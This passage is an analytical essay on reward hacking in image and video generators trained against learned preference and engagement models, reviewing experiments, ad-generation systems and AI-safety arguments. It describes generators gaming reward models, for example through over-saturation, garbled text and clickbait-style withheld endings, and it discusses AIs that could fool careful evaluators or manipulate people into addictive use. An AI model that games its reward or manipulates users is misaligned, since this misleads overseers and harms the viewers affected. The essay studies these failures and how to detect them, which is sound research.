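| Aesthetic score (the target) | 5.51 | 6.00 | 6.07 | 5.97 |
| HPS | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.278 |
| ImageReward (another preference model) | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.998 |
| PickScore | 21.29 | 20.99 | 21.31 | 21.56 |
| Diversity (average difference between pictures) | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.517 | 0.653 |

HPS fell with all six existing methods, and ImageReward and diversity each fell with five of them. TDPO reduced diversity by 20%. A loss of diversity is easy to miss when looking at one picture at a time, because each can look fine even if the generator keeps producing similar ones.

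The same thing happens with other targets. Ba and colleagues trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score, which rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on HPS. Its pictures became vivid and over-saturated, and its scores for including the right objects and matching the prompt fell. Its metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. When they trained it on an object detector's score instead, it made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and its aesthetic and preference scores fell.

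Some exploits are patterns of fine detail, much like the speckle that raises an encoding model's prediction. Ye and colleagues write that using gradients to adjust a generator's starting noise often raises the score through barely visible high-frequency patterns, but damages the texture. Sun and colleagues saw exaggerated contrast and over-stylised pictures after training with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators.

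Other exploits change what a picture shows. *AutoRubric-T2I* shows an image optimised for HPSv3, a later version of HPS, that scores highly despite breaking constraints in its prompt. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a generator trained on both their own preference model and checks on the prompt. The generator repeatedly added unrequested, garbled writing and drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

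### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − λ · KL

where a larger λ keeps the optimised model closer to the original. In their language-model experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but gave no better gold score at any given KL. It worked much like stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

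The effect of KL penalties on image generators is less clear. Ban and colleagues used a weak penalty, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.001, but didn't report results without it. Even with this penalty, generators trained only on a preference score got worse at following prompts.

Yan and colleagues tested something similar. In the last stage of making each picture, their method penalises the squared distance from the picture the original generator would have made. (For two normal distributions with the same spread, KL is proportional to the squared distance between their averages.) With PickScore as the target, adding this penalty to the rest of the method only raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244 and the aesthetic score from 5.77 to 5.81. Most of the method's gain came from applying the preference reward only in the middle stage, after the picture has taken shape but before its details are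 settled.

Early stopping helps only if the generator is better at some point during training than it was at the start. Ban and colleagues checked each generator at five points during training, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare its pictures with the original generator's. When PickScore was the only reward, the original won at all five points. When their own preference model was the only reward, the generator won 51% of comparisons at its best point. If there was a better stopping point, it probably came before the first check or between two checks.

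### Checking with other reward models

A second reward model, like a validation encoder, can reveal errors specific to the first. Ba and colleagues counted how many pictures beat the original generator's on all four scores. Training on HPS alone raised HPS in 88% of pictures, but only 8% improved on all four scores. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, about 6% of pictures would improve on all four by chance.

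This check misses faults that none of the reward models detect. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 human-labelled pairs of pictures in which one picture had a visible defect, such as an extra limb or a bent tennis racket, and the other didn't. HPS gave the defect-free picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did in 68%. The aesthetic score was higher for the defect-free picture in only 42% of pairs, so it was higher for the defective one more often than not.

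Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward for this fault alone. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained anything unrealistic, using about 200 examples to refine the wording of the question, and took the probability of "no" as the reward. The reward was higher for the picture without the fault in 80% of pairs. They then added it to HPS training and tested the generator on the WISE benchmark. Compared with HPS training alone, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while aesthetic quality fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding the object detector's score instead raised realism only to 0.48. HPS training alone still improved on the original generator, which scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetic quality, so a generator can pick up faults that its reward model ignores and still improve overall, at least for a while.

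### Combining rewards

Ban and colleagues combined their preference model with checklists. For each prompt, one AI model wrote an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions on what the picture should contain, and another answered them during training. For prompts that left little room for invention, a second checklist penalised unrequested additions. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator to the original, FLUX.2-dev.

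| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 51% | 42% |
| Content checklist only | 37% | 37% |
| Both | 59% | 56% |
| Both, plus the check on additions | 64% | 56% |
| Average of two trained generators | 66% | 57% |

Either reward alone produced a generator no better than the original or clearly worse, while the two together produced a real gain in both judges' scores. A generator that omits requested objects to make a prettier picture scores lower on the checklist, and one that includes them without any style scores lower on preference.

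The researchers also built detectors for garbled writing and unwanted realism. At first they gave the generator extra reward for passing the detectors, but its win rate with Gemini was only 53%. They did better with a veto that cancels any positive preference reward when a detector finds a fault and otherwise does nothing. This version won 63%, perhaps because avoiding a fault earned no reward, so there was no new score to maximise in training. The veto didn't improve on the 64% achieved without detectors, but the two generators failed on largely different prompts. Averaging their weights gave the 66% in the last row.

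Collecting more votes also helped. Generators won 54% of comparisons when the preference model used to train them was fitted to 10,000 votes, 61% with 500,000 votes and 64% with the full set.

Sun and colleagues changed training so that small differences in score count for less. They stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation and raised the advantages to a power greater than one. On GenEval, a test that uses object detectors to check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, their method scored 0.67 with the generator FLUX.1, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. With a smaller generator, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51.

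Ye and colleagues searched only the low-frequency part of the starting noise, which controls a picture's broad layout. This raised the aesthetic score more than searching all frequencies did (6.49 versus 5.96), and they argue that it also blocks exploits that rely on fine texture. It may well do so, but the search can still over-saturate colours or leave out objects, because those are broad changes.

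### A ceiling for each prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to using the same target score for every prompt. Many methods minimise C − s, where s is the picture's score and C is a constant meant as an upper limit on it. Pictures for some prompts can't score as highly as pictures for others, so for those prompts the generator may be able to approach C only by exploiting errors in the preference model. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so this loss pushes every score upwards without limit.

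Their alternative sets the targets by experiment. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and the researchers keep the scores of any picture that no other picture equals or beats on every reward model. Training then moves the scores of new pictures towards these targets, pairing scores with targets to minimise the total squared distance.

Ceilings alone seem to have made little difference. With simple versions of them, 28% to 30% of pictures beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP, about the same as with ordinary training on a weighted sum of rewards. Adding the pairing method raised this to 34%, and dropping the less accurate reward models when an AI monitor detected signs of collapse raised it to 39%. The largest gain, to 48%, came from loosening the ceiling by letting the targets rise during training, once only the more accurate reward models remained.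 The generator was trained to raise its ICT and HP scores, so the 48% isn't an independent result.

### What people chose

All the results on trained generators described so far come from automatic scores or AI judges. Ba and colleagues also asked ten people to compare pictures from their full method with pictures from other generators.

| Compared with | People preferred the full method |
|---|---|
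| Original generator | 76% |
| Generator trained on HPS alone | 74% |
| Generator trained on HP alone | 61% |

The HPS-trained generator lost almost as often as the untrained one, which suggests that people saw little improvement even though training had raised HPS in most pictures. The generator trained on HP, a more accurate reward model, did better. This evidence is indirect, because nobody compared either trained generator with the untrained one. The sample is also small. All the reported percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 93, so each comparison may rest on only about 93 judgements.

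Yan and colleagues also ran a user study, this time with PickScore as the target. People preferred pictures from the team's method to those from two untrained generators and two generators trained with existing methods.

The largest human test is Ban and colleagues' entry on the live Arena leaderboard, where scores work like chess ratings. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 after training, so the trained version would be expected to win about 60% of comparisons with the original. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to winning about 53%. Optimising against a model of human preference can therefore produce pictures that people prefer, when other rewards keep the generator faithful to its prompts.

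Ban and colleagues didn't submit the generators trained on preference alone to the leaderboard, so the only evidence that these were worse comes from the AI judges. For the two generators that people did vote on, the AI judges' win rates were within about ten points of the rates implied by the votes, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust the judges. With Ideogram 4, the generator trained on the preference model and a reward for legible text, without the checklists, won only 27% of comparisons according to Gemini and 29% according to GPT-5.4. An error of ten points wouldn't change that verdict, but it could change the one on FLUX.2-dev, where the two judges gave 51% and 42%.

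New votes could also improve the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers refit the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, the final gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they didn't test. The extra term offsets some of the later losses but not the ordinary selection effect, which α already includes. Ban and colleagues report using the live votes to rank their finished generators, but don't report using them to refit the reward model on the generators' pictures.

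## The argument from superstimuli to reward hacking

The experiments on neurons, brain regions and image generators suggest an argument about optimising against any learned model of human response:

1. Strong optimisation of a predicted response leads to stimuli unlike those used to fit the predictor.
2. Predictors make larger errors on such stimuli.
3. The search favours errors that raise the score.
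4. Even if the predictor is perfect, the stimulus that maximises a response may lack what the response normally indicates.
5. Generators optimised against models of human judgement are like model-guided searches for neurons in these respects.

If all five premises are true, a high approval score after strong optimisation is weak evidence that people would approve of the output, and their approval is weaker evidence than usual that the output is good.

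A score is evidence that people would like a video if liked videos get that score more often than disliked ones do. Suppose that among ordinary videos, 20% of those people would like score above 9, and only 1% of the others do. A score above 9 then multiplies the odds that people would like the video by 20. Suppose a developer then trains a generator until 99% of its videos that people would like score above 9, and 95% of the others do too. A score above 9 now multiplies the odds by only 1.04. The training may still have increased the share of videos people would like, but we can no longer tell from the score.

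### Staying near natural images

A free search over pixels produces strange images. Developers can avoid them by using a generator to keep the search close to natural images. An unsteered diffusion model isn't searching for the most face-like image possible, so any pull towards extremes comes from the score that steers it.

This is a good objection to the first premise, but a picture can look natural and still be unlike the predictor's training data. The data may include cookery programmes and car chases but no car chase through a cookery class, and a good generator could make a realistic picture of one.

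The protection also depends on how developers use the generator. Searching the codes of a fixed generator can find only what it could already make, but training the generator changes what it tends to make. Developers often add a KL penalty to limit this change, as *VGA-BenchV2* (2026) proposes for video generators trained on a learned aesthetic score.

A limit on KL still leaves room for exploits. Suppose the original generator makes a certain kind of video with probability q, and training leads it to make only that kind, in the same proportions as before. Then

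KL = log(1/q)

A KL of 10 therefore allows a generator to specialise completely in a kind of video that it originally made once in 22,000 attempts. Occasional exploits need a much smaller KL. If the original generator made a kind of video once in a million attempts and the trained version makes it once in a hundred, the KL is only about 0.08.

The first premise is therefore most plausible when developers train a generator for a long time, and may well be false when they choose from a few hundred outputs of a fixed generator.

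### Wrong about the size, right about the direction

Many images designed with encoding models drove neurons in mice and monkeys, so the models must have generalised to some extent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly points out that image classifiers may still be reliable enough for their purpose, even though they make mistakes on adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person.

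The second premise is only that errors get larger, which is compatible with this. In the neuron experiments, the models often predicted correctly that a designed image would produce a strong response but were wrong about how strong. Designed images also beat average photographs much more consistently than they beat the best photographs from a large collection. By analogy, an optimised video's high score is better evidence that it beats a typical video than that it beats the best existing ones, or that the improvement is as large as predicted.

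Even the weaker claim can fail, as when training on the preference score HPS seemed to make little difference to which pictures people preferred.

Whether a predictor is reliable enough also depends on who chooses its inputs. A classifier that correctly labels 99% of holiday photographs may be wrong about nearly every picture designed to fool it. A developer who optimises against a predictor is closer to someone designing such pictures, even without intending to fool it.

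### When a search doesn't favour overestimates

The third premise sounds like a mathematical certainty, since picking the highest score favours candidates that the predictor overrates. But there is an exception. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the stimuli for which it predicts p, the average real response is also p:

E[r | p] = p

If the predictor is calibrated on a pool of candidates and developers choose the highest-scoring one, the expected overestimate is zero. Developers can bring the predictor closer to calibration by shrinking its predictions towards the average, as in the earlier correction for the optimizer's curse.

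Calibration on one set of stimuli doesn't guarantee calibration on another. Suppose a predictor gives many ordinary videos a 90% chance of being liked, and viewers like them 90% of the time. It also gives 90% to a rare kind of video that viewers like only 30% of the time. If one ordinary video in 10,000 is of this kind, it will barely affect a calibration check. After optimisation, this kind could make up most of the generator's output, and the predictor would still give those videos 90%.

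The third premise therefore depends on the first. If the developers have calibrated the predictor, a search among familiar stimuli won't necessarily favour overestimates, but a search that changes which stimuli are common can undo the calibration.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes two ways to deal with exploitable predictors. Researchers can try to make the predictors harder to exploit, or design the whole system to work safely even if some parts remain exploitable. The paper favours the second approach because few people are working on it and it may be tractable, but says this approach needs further development.

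### Can anyone hack a neuron?

The images evolved for face neurons support the fourth premise, because they drove the neurons strongly without looking much like faces.

A neuron has no goal, so an image that makes it fire doesn't undermine one. If researchers only want the neuron to fire, a superstimulus is a success, and on this view "hacking" is the wrong word for it.

That is right about many of the experiments, but reward hacking requires only that somebody has a goal and uses the response as a proxy for it. Holding a match under a thermostat's sensor can turn off the heating in a cold room. The sensor has no goal and correctly measures the temperature around it, but the people in the room want to be warm. Likewise, if researchers used a face neuron's firing to search for pictures of faces, the evolved images would fail to meet their goal.

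An image that drives neurons strongly may also be unpleasant to look at. Carlos Ponce, who helped develop XDREAM, agreed with Yong (2019, *AI Evolved Creepy Images to Please a Monkey Brain*) that its images are unsettling. He suggested that they also stimulate people's visual cells, in a way that makes people uncomfortable. This is one researcher's guess, but if it is right, a generator that maximised such a response could make pictures that people dislike.

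### A brief flash and a considered judgement

A person's considered judgement is much harder to exploit than a neuron's response to an image shown for 100 milliseconds, because the person can use several sources of evidence and change their mind later. Someone judging a film draws on the plot, the acting, memories of other films and perhaps a conversation afterwards, and something that exploits one of these may fail on the others. If the film disappoints them, they may avoid the director's next one.

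This is a serious objection to treating human judgement like a neuron's firing, but developers seldom train on considered judgements. Clicks and quick choices between two pictures are cheaper to collect, and people click on a video before they have watched it. The objection is therefore weaker for a score fitted to first reactions than for one fitted to the judgements of people who had time to examine the whole output and its consequences.

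The experiments on altered photographs don't settle how much reflection protects people, because participants reported what they saw in a picture, not what they thought of it after reflection.

### Fooling a careful evaluator

On AI safety forums, some writers have argued that enough optimisation could defeat even careful human judgement. In one thought experiment, people use an AI to search possible futures for the best one. They examine each candidate in every way they can, but any inspection is far simpler than a whole future, so some terrible futures will pass.

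A siren world is a future that someone has designed to look irresistible while hiding something terrible. Even without a designer, a wide enough search for the future that most impresses the inspectors may find a marketing world, which is extremely good at impressing them and may be bad in other ways. The search could pass over a good future because its inhabitants have no reason to spend their time impressing an observer.

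One reply is that convincing fakes should be rarer than good futures, since a fake needs both something bad and a way to hide it. Their rarity helps if people choose at random among the futures that pass inspection, but not much if they choose the highest-scoring one, because a single fake can get the highest score however rare fakes are.

The thought experiment therefore leads to a practical proposal to search less hard. People could choose at random among acceptable options or search only a small set. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible futures, very few compared with all conceivable ones.

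Choosing at random among high-scoring images can help when a predictor wrongly gives one image in 10,000 a score of 10, as in the earlier example. Picking the highest score from 100,000 images almost certainly selects one of these overrated images. Picking at random from the top 1% does so only about 1% of the time, and the expected real response is about 2.4. This is slightly below the 2.9 from the best of 1,000 images when none is overrated in this way.

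Critics of the proposal point out that accepting a lower score doesn't by itself improve anything the inspection leaves out. If the score doesn't measure whether a video is truthful, a video with a middling score isn't necessarily more truthful than one with a top score. Searching less hard avoids selecting for deception, but the developer still has to look for truthfulness separately.

A second argument is that an AI trying to help might in effect search for adversarial examples to people's values when they ask it to find what they most want. These could include more addictive games and social media, or false arguments that almost everyone finds persuasive. Someone who wants to manipulate people also has an advantage over someone who wants to protect them, because it is easy to measure whether a person has changed their mind but hard to measure whether they did so for good reasons.

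*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about experiments on altered images, raises similar worries about people becoming addicted, outraged or willing to buy whatever a company tells them to. The experiments give only limited support for these worries, because slightly shifting people's choices between nearly identical pictures is much easier than controlling what they buy or believe.

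These arguments also raise the philosophical question of how a person's judgement could be mistaken if their own values are the standard for what is good for them. One answer is that people's values give sensible guidance only in situations fairly similar to those they know, so their reactions to very strange options may be close to arbitrary. Another is that a person's judgements can conflict. If someone watches a video to the end and the next day wishes they hadn't, we can call one of those reactions mistaken by the person's own standards.

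People may also be able to notice when something has gone wrong. They can reject an appealing impulse after thinking it through, or reject an argument for doing something cruel because it feels wrong. But having both checks helps less if the same thing can mislead both, as when someone joins a cult because its members are welcoming and its doctrine seems to make sense.

### Whether we need a grader that can't be fooled

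In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner accepts that a capable AI searching for a high grade would exploit errors in the grader, but argues that developers can avoid the problem. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and argues that developers should try to train an AI that cares about what the grade was meant to measure instead of the grade itself.

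Suppose a mother wants her two children to work hard at school. The first child wants her to think well of him, so he gains if he finds a way to fool her. The second wants to work hard, so he has no reason to look for a way to fool her, and he has a reason not to fool himself about how hard he is working. The second child could do well even if neither he nor his mother could correctly judge every possible plan.

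Other researchers reply that developers would still have to teach the AI the right goal, usually by rewarding examples of good behaviour. If developers want an AI to make diamonds but sometimes mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value the pictures. It would pursue the wrong goal without trying to fool anybody. Turner's supporters answer that an AI's values needn't be perfect to produce good results, but critics think that some imperfections could be disastrous in a very capable AI. They disagree partly about whether it is easier to teach a goal well enough than to build a grader that can withstand a determined search for its mistakes.

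Turner's argument is about what a trained AI is trying to achieve, not whether developers use scores in training. Reward hacking can occur even if an image generator isn't trying to get a high score when it makes a picture, because training repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise the score. The generators that drifted towards garbled writing and over-saturated colours didn't need to be trying to fool anyone. Best-of-n is closer to what Turner warns against, because a grader directly chooses the final output.

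### Advertising systems already in use

The fifth premise is that the lessons from neurons also apply to generators trained on human responses. Two video platforms have tested such generators on real users, and the results resemble those from neurons in some ways and differ in others.

In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system at ByteDance that plans TikTok adverts and makes them with video generators and editing tools. To collect data, they made groups of 12 videos for the same product and showed them at random to people in a reserved share of the platform's traffic. They kept videos with at least 1,000 views, paired the most and least clicked in each group, and trained a reward model on about a million of these pairs.

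The reward model correctly picked the more clicked video in 61% of held-out pairs. Some of its mistakes must be due to chance in the clicks, so even a perfect predictor couldn't get every pair right. If all 12 videos had a true click rate of 2% and got 1,000 views each, the most clicked would get about 27 clicks and the least clicked about 13 by chance alone.

Bu and colleagues trained a second reward model to detect poor quality, including clickbait. It matched people's quality judgements on 69.5% of held-out pairs but picked the more clicked video only 53% of the time. Quality and clicks therefore seem only weakly related among these videos, although noise in both measurements would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

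The researchers then trained the system with one or both rewards. The table shows how often each reward model rated the resulting videos higher than those made before this training.

| Reward used in training | Click model prefers the new video | Quality model prefers the new video |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks alone didn't noticeably lower the quality score, but it did little to raise it. The same models supplied the rewards and scored the results, so these figures can't show whether the training exploited the models' errors.

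The live test is better evidence. After training, the system's adverts got 2.7% more clicks per view in relative terms, and the rate of conversions, such as purchases, rose by 2.6%. Some of this gain may have come from an earlier stage of training that used the click data directly, without the reward model. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that optimising against learned models of human response always fails.

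It also shows that v depends on whose interests we consider. For an advertiser, v might be sales, and the conversion rate rose even though the training mostly rewarded clicks. For viewers, v might be whether they were glad to have seen the advert or bought the product, which Bu and colleagues don't report measuring.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users. It generates adverts to suit viewers' predicted interests. Its main reward combines real responses, such as clicks and purchases, with predictions from the platform's ranking models. Two other scores, for video quality and for how well the video matches the viewer's interests, act as minimum standards:

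R = F − λ₁ max(0, τ₁ − Q) − λ₂ max(0, τ₂ − M)

Here F is the main reward, Q is quality, M is the match with the viewer's interests, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the minimum scores. A video loses reward if Q or M falls below its minimum but gains nothing if either rises further above it. The generator therefore gains less by exploiting the quality model than it would under an ordinary weighted sum.

In live tests, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% compared with a strong existing recommender. Part of this gain came from a better way of representing videos, which raised revenue by 0.90% without generating any videos. The generator and the rest of the system therefore added about 1%.

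Cheng and colleagues also compared their generated videos with those from a more rigid production process. An automated judge preferred the new videos 70% of the time and the old ones 29%, while people preferred the new videos 53% of the time and the old ones 34%. People also favoured the new videos overall, but by a much smaller margin. This resembles the experiments in which encoding models found effective images but overestimated their effects.

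Platforms can measure real responses from far more people than neuroscientists can. If 2% of views lead to a click, reliably detecting a 2.7% relative increase takes about a million views of each version, by a standard calculation. That is a small number for a large platform, whereas the brain-scan comparisons with the best photographs each had six participants. A platform can therefore find and correct a gap between p and r much faster, if it runs the test. But more data on clicks won't show whether people value what they clicked on, so it does little to close the gap between r and v.

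### A video generator trained on predicted engagement

A hypothetical case shows which failures each test would find. A platform uses its viewing records to train a model that predicts what share of a video people will watch, then trains a video generator to raise that prediction. Let p be the predicted share, r the share people actually watch, and v whether they think the next day that the video was worth their time.

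| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share watched (p) | 40% | 70% |
| Real share watched (r) | 40% | 50% |
| Viewers who say it was worth their time (v) | 60% | 45% |

The model predicted a gain of 30 percentage points, but only 10 appeared. Meanwhile, fewer people thought the videos were worth watching. Suppose that four things went wrong:

- **Invisible flicker.** The generator adds a faint pattern that raises the prediction but has no effect on viewers.
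- **Fast cuts.** In the viewing records, skilled film-makers used more fast cuts, so the model learned to give them a high score. The generator uses them without the skill.
- **Withheld endings.** Each video promises a surprise and delays it until the last second. People keep watching, then find the surprise disappointing.
- **Sameness.** Each video is fine on its own, but the generator keeps making similar ones, and people get bored after a few weeks.

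| Test | Flicker | Fast cuts | Withheld endings | Sameness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on older, held-out videos | No | No | No | No |
| Second predictor with different features, fitted to the same records | Probably | No | No | No |
| People checking single videos against a list of faults | No | If listed | If listed | No |
| Live test of how much people watch | Yes | Yes | No | Only if long enough |
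| Survey the next day | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Tracking whether viewers return over several months | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

High accuracy on older videos would be falsely reassuring, because those videos don't contain the new exploits. The second predictor would probably be unaffected by the flicker, but it would also overrate fast cuts because it was trained on the same records. If it predicted that people would watch 62% of the new videos, then 8 of the 20 percentage points by which the first model overestimated viewing would be specific to that model, and the other 12 would be common to both.

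The live test would reveal the full 20-point error but not its cause. To find the cause, the platform could remove the flicker from some videos and slow down the cuts in others, then test those versions separately. The withheld endings would look like a success in the live test, since they make people watch for longer. To identify them as a problem, the platform would need to measure what viewers think afterwards or have a person look specifically for this trick.

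The platform could miss the sameness if it tested only one generated video in each person's usual feed, because the feed would still be varied. To detect the sameness, the platform would have to give some viewers feeds full of generated videos and compare them with other viewers for long enough to see whether the first group got bored.

Surveys have weaknesses too. Viewers who disliked the videos most may have left the platform, so they won't answer. And if the platform starts to reward the generator for good survey answers, the answers become another proxy. The generator might learn to end every video with a friendly message that makes people answer more generously without making the video more worthwhile. The platform would then need another measure of what viewers value, one it hadn't used in training, to check whether the survey was still as reliable as before.
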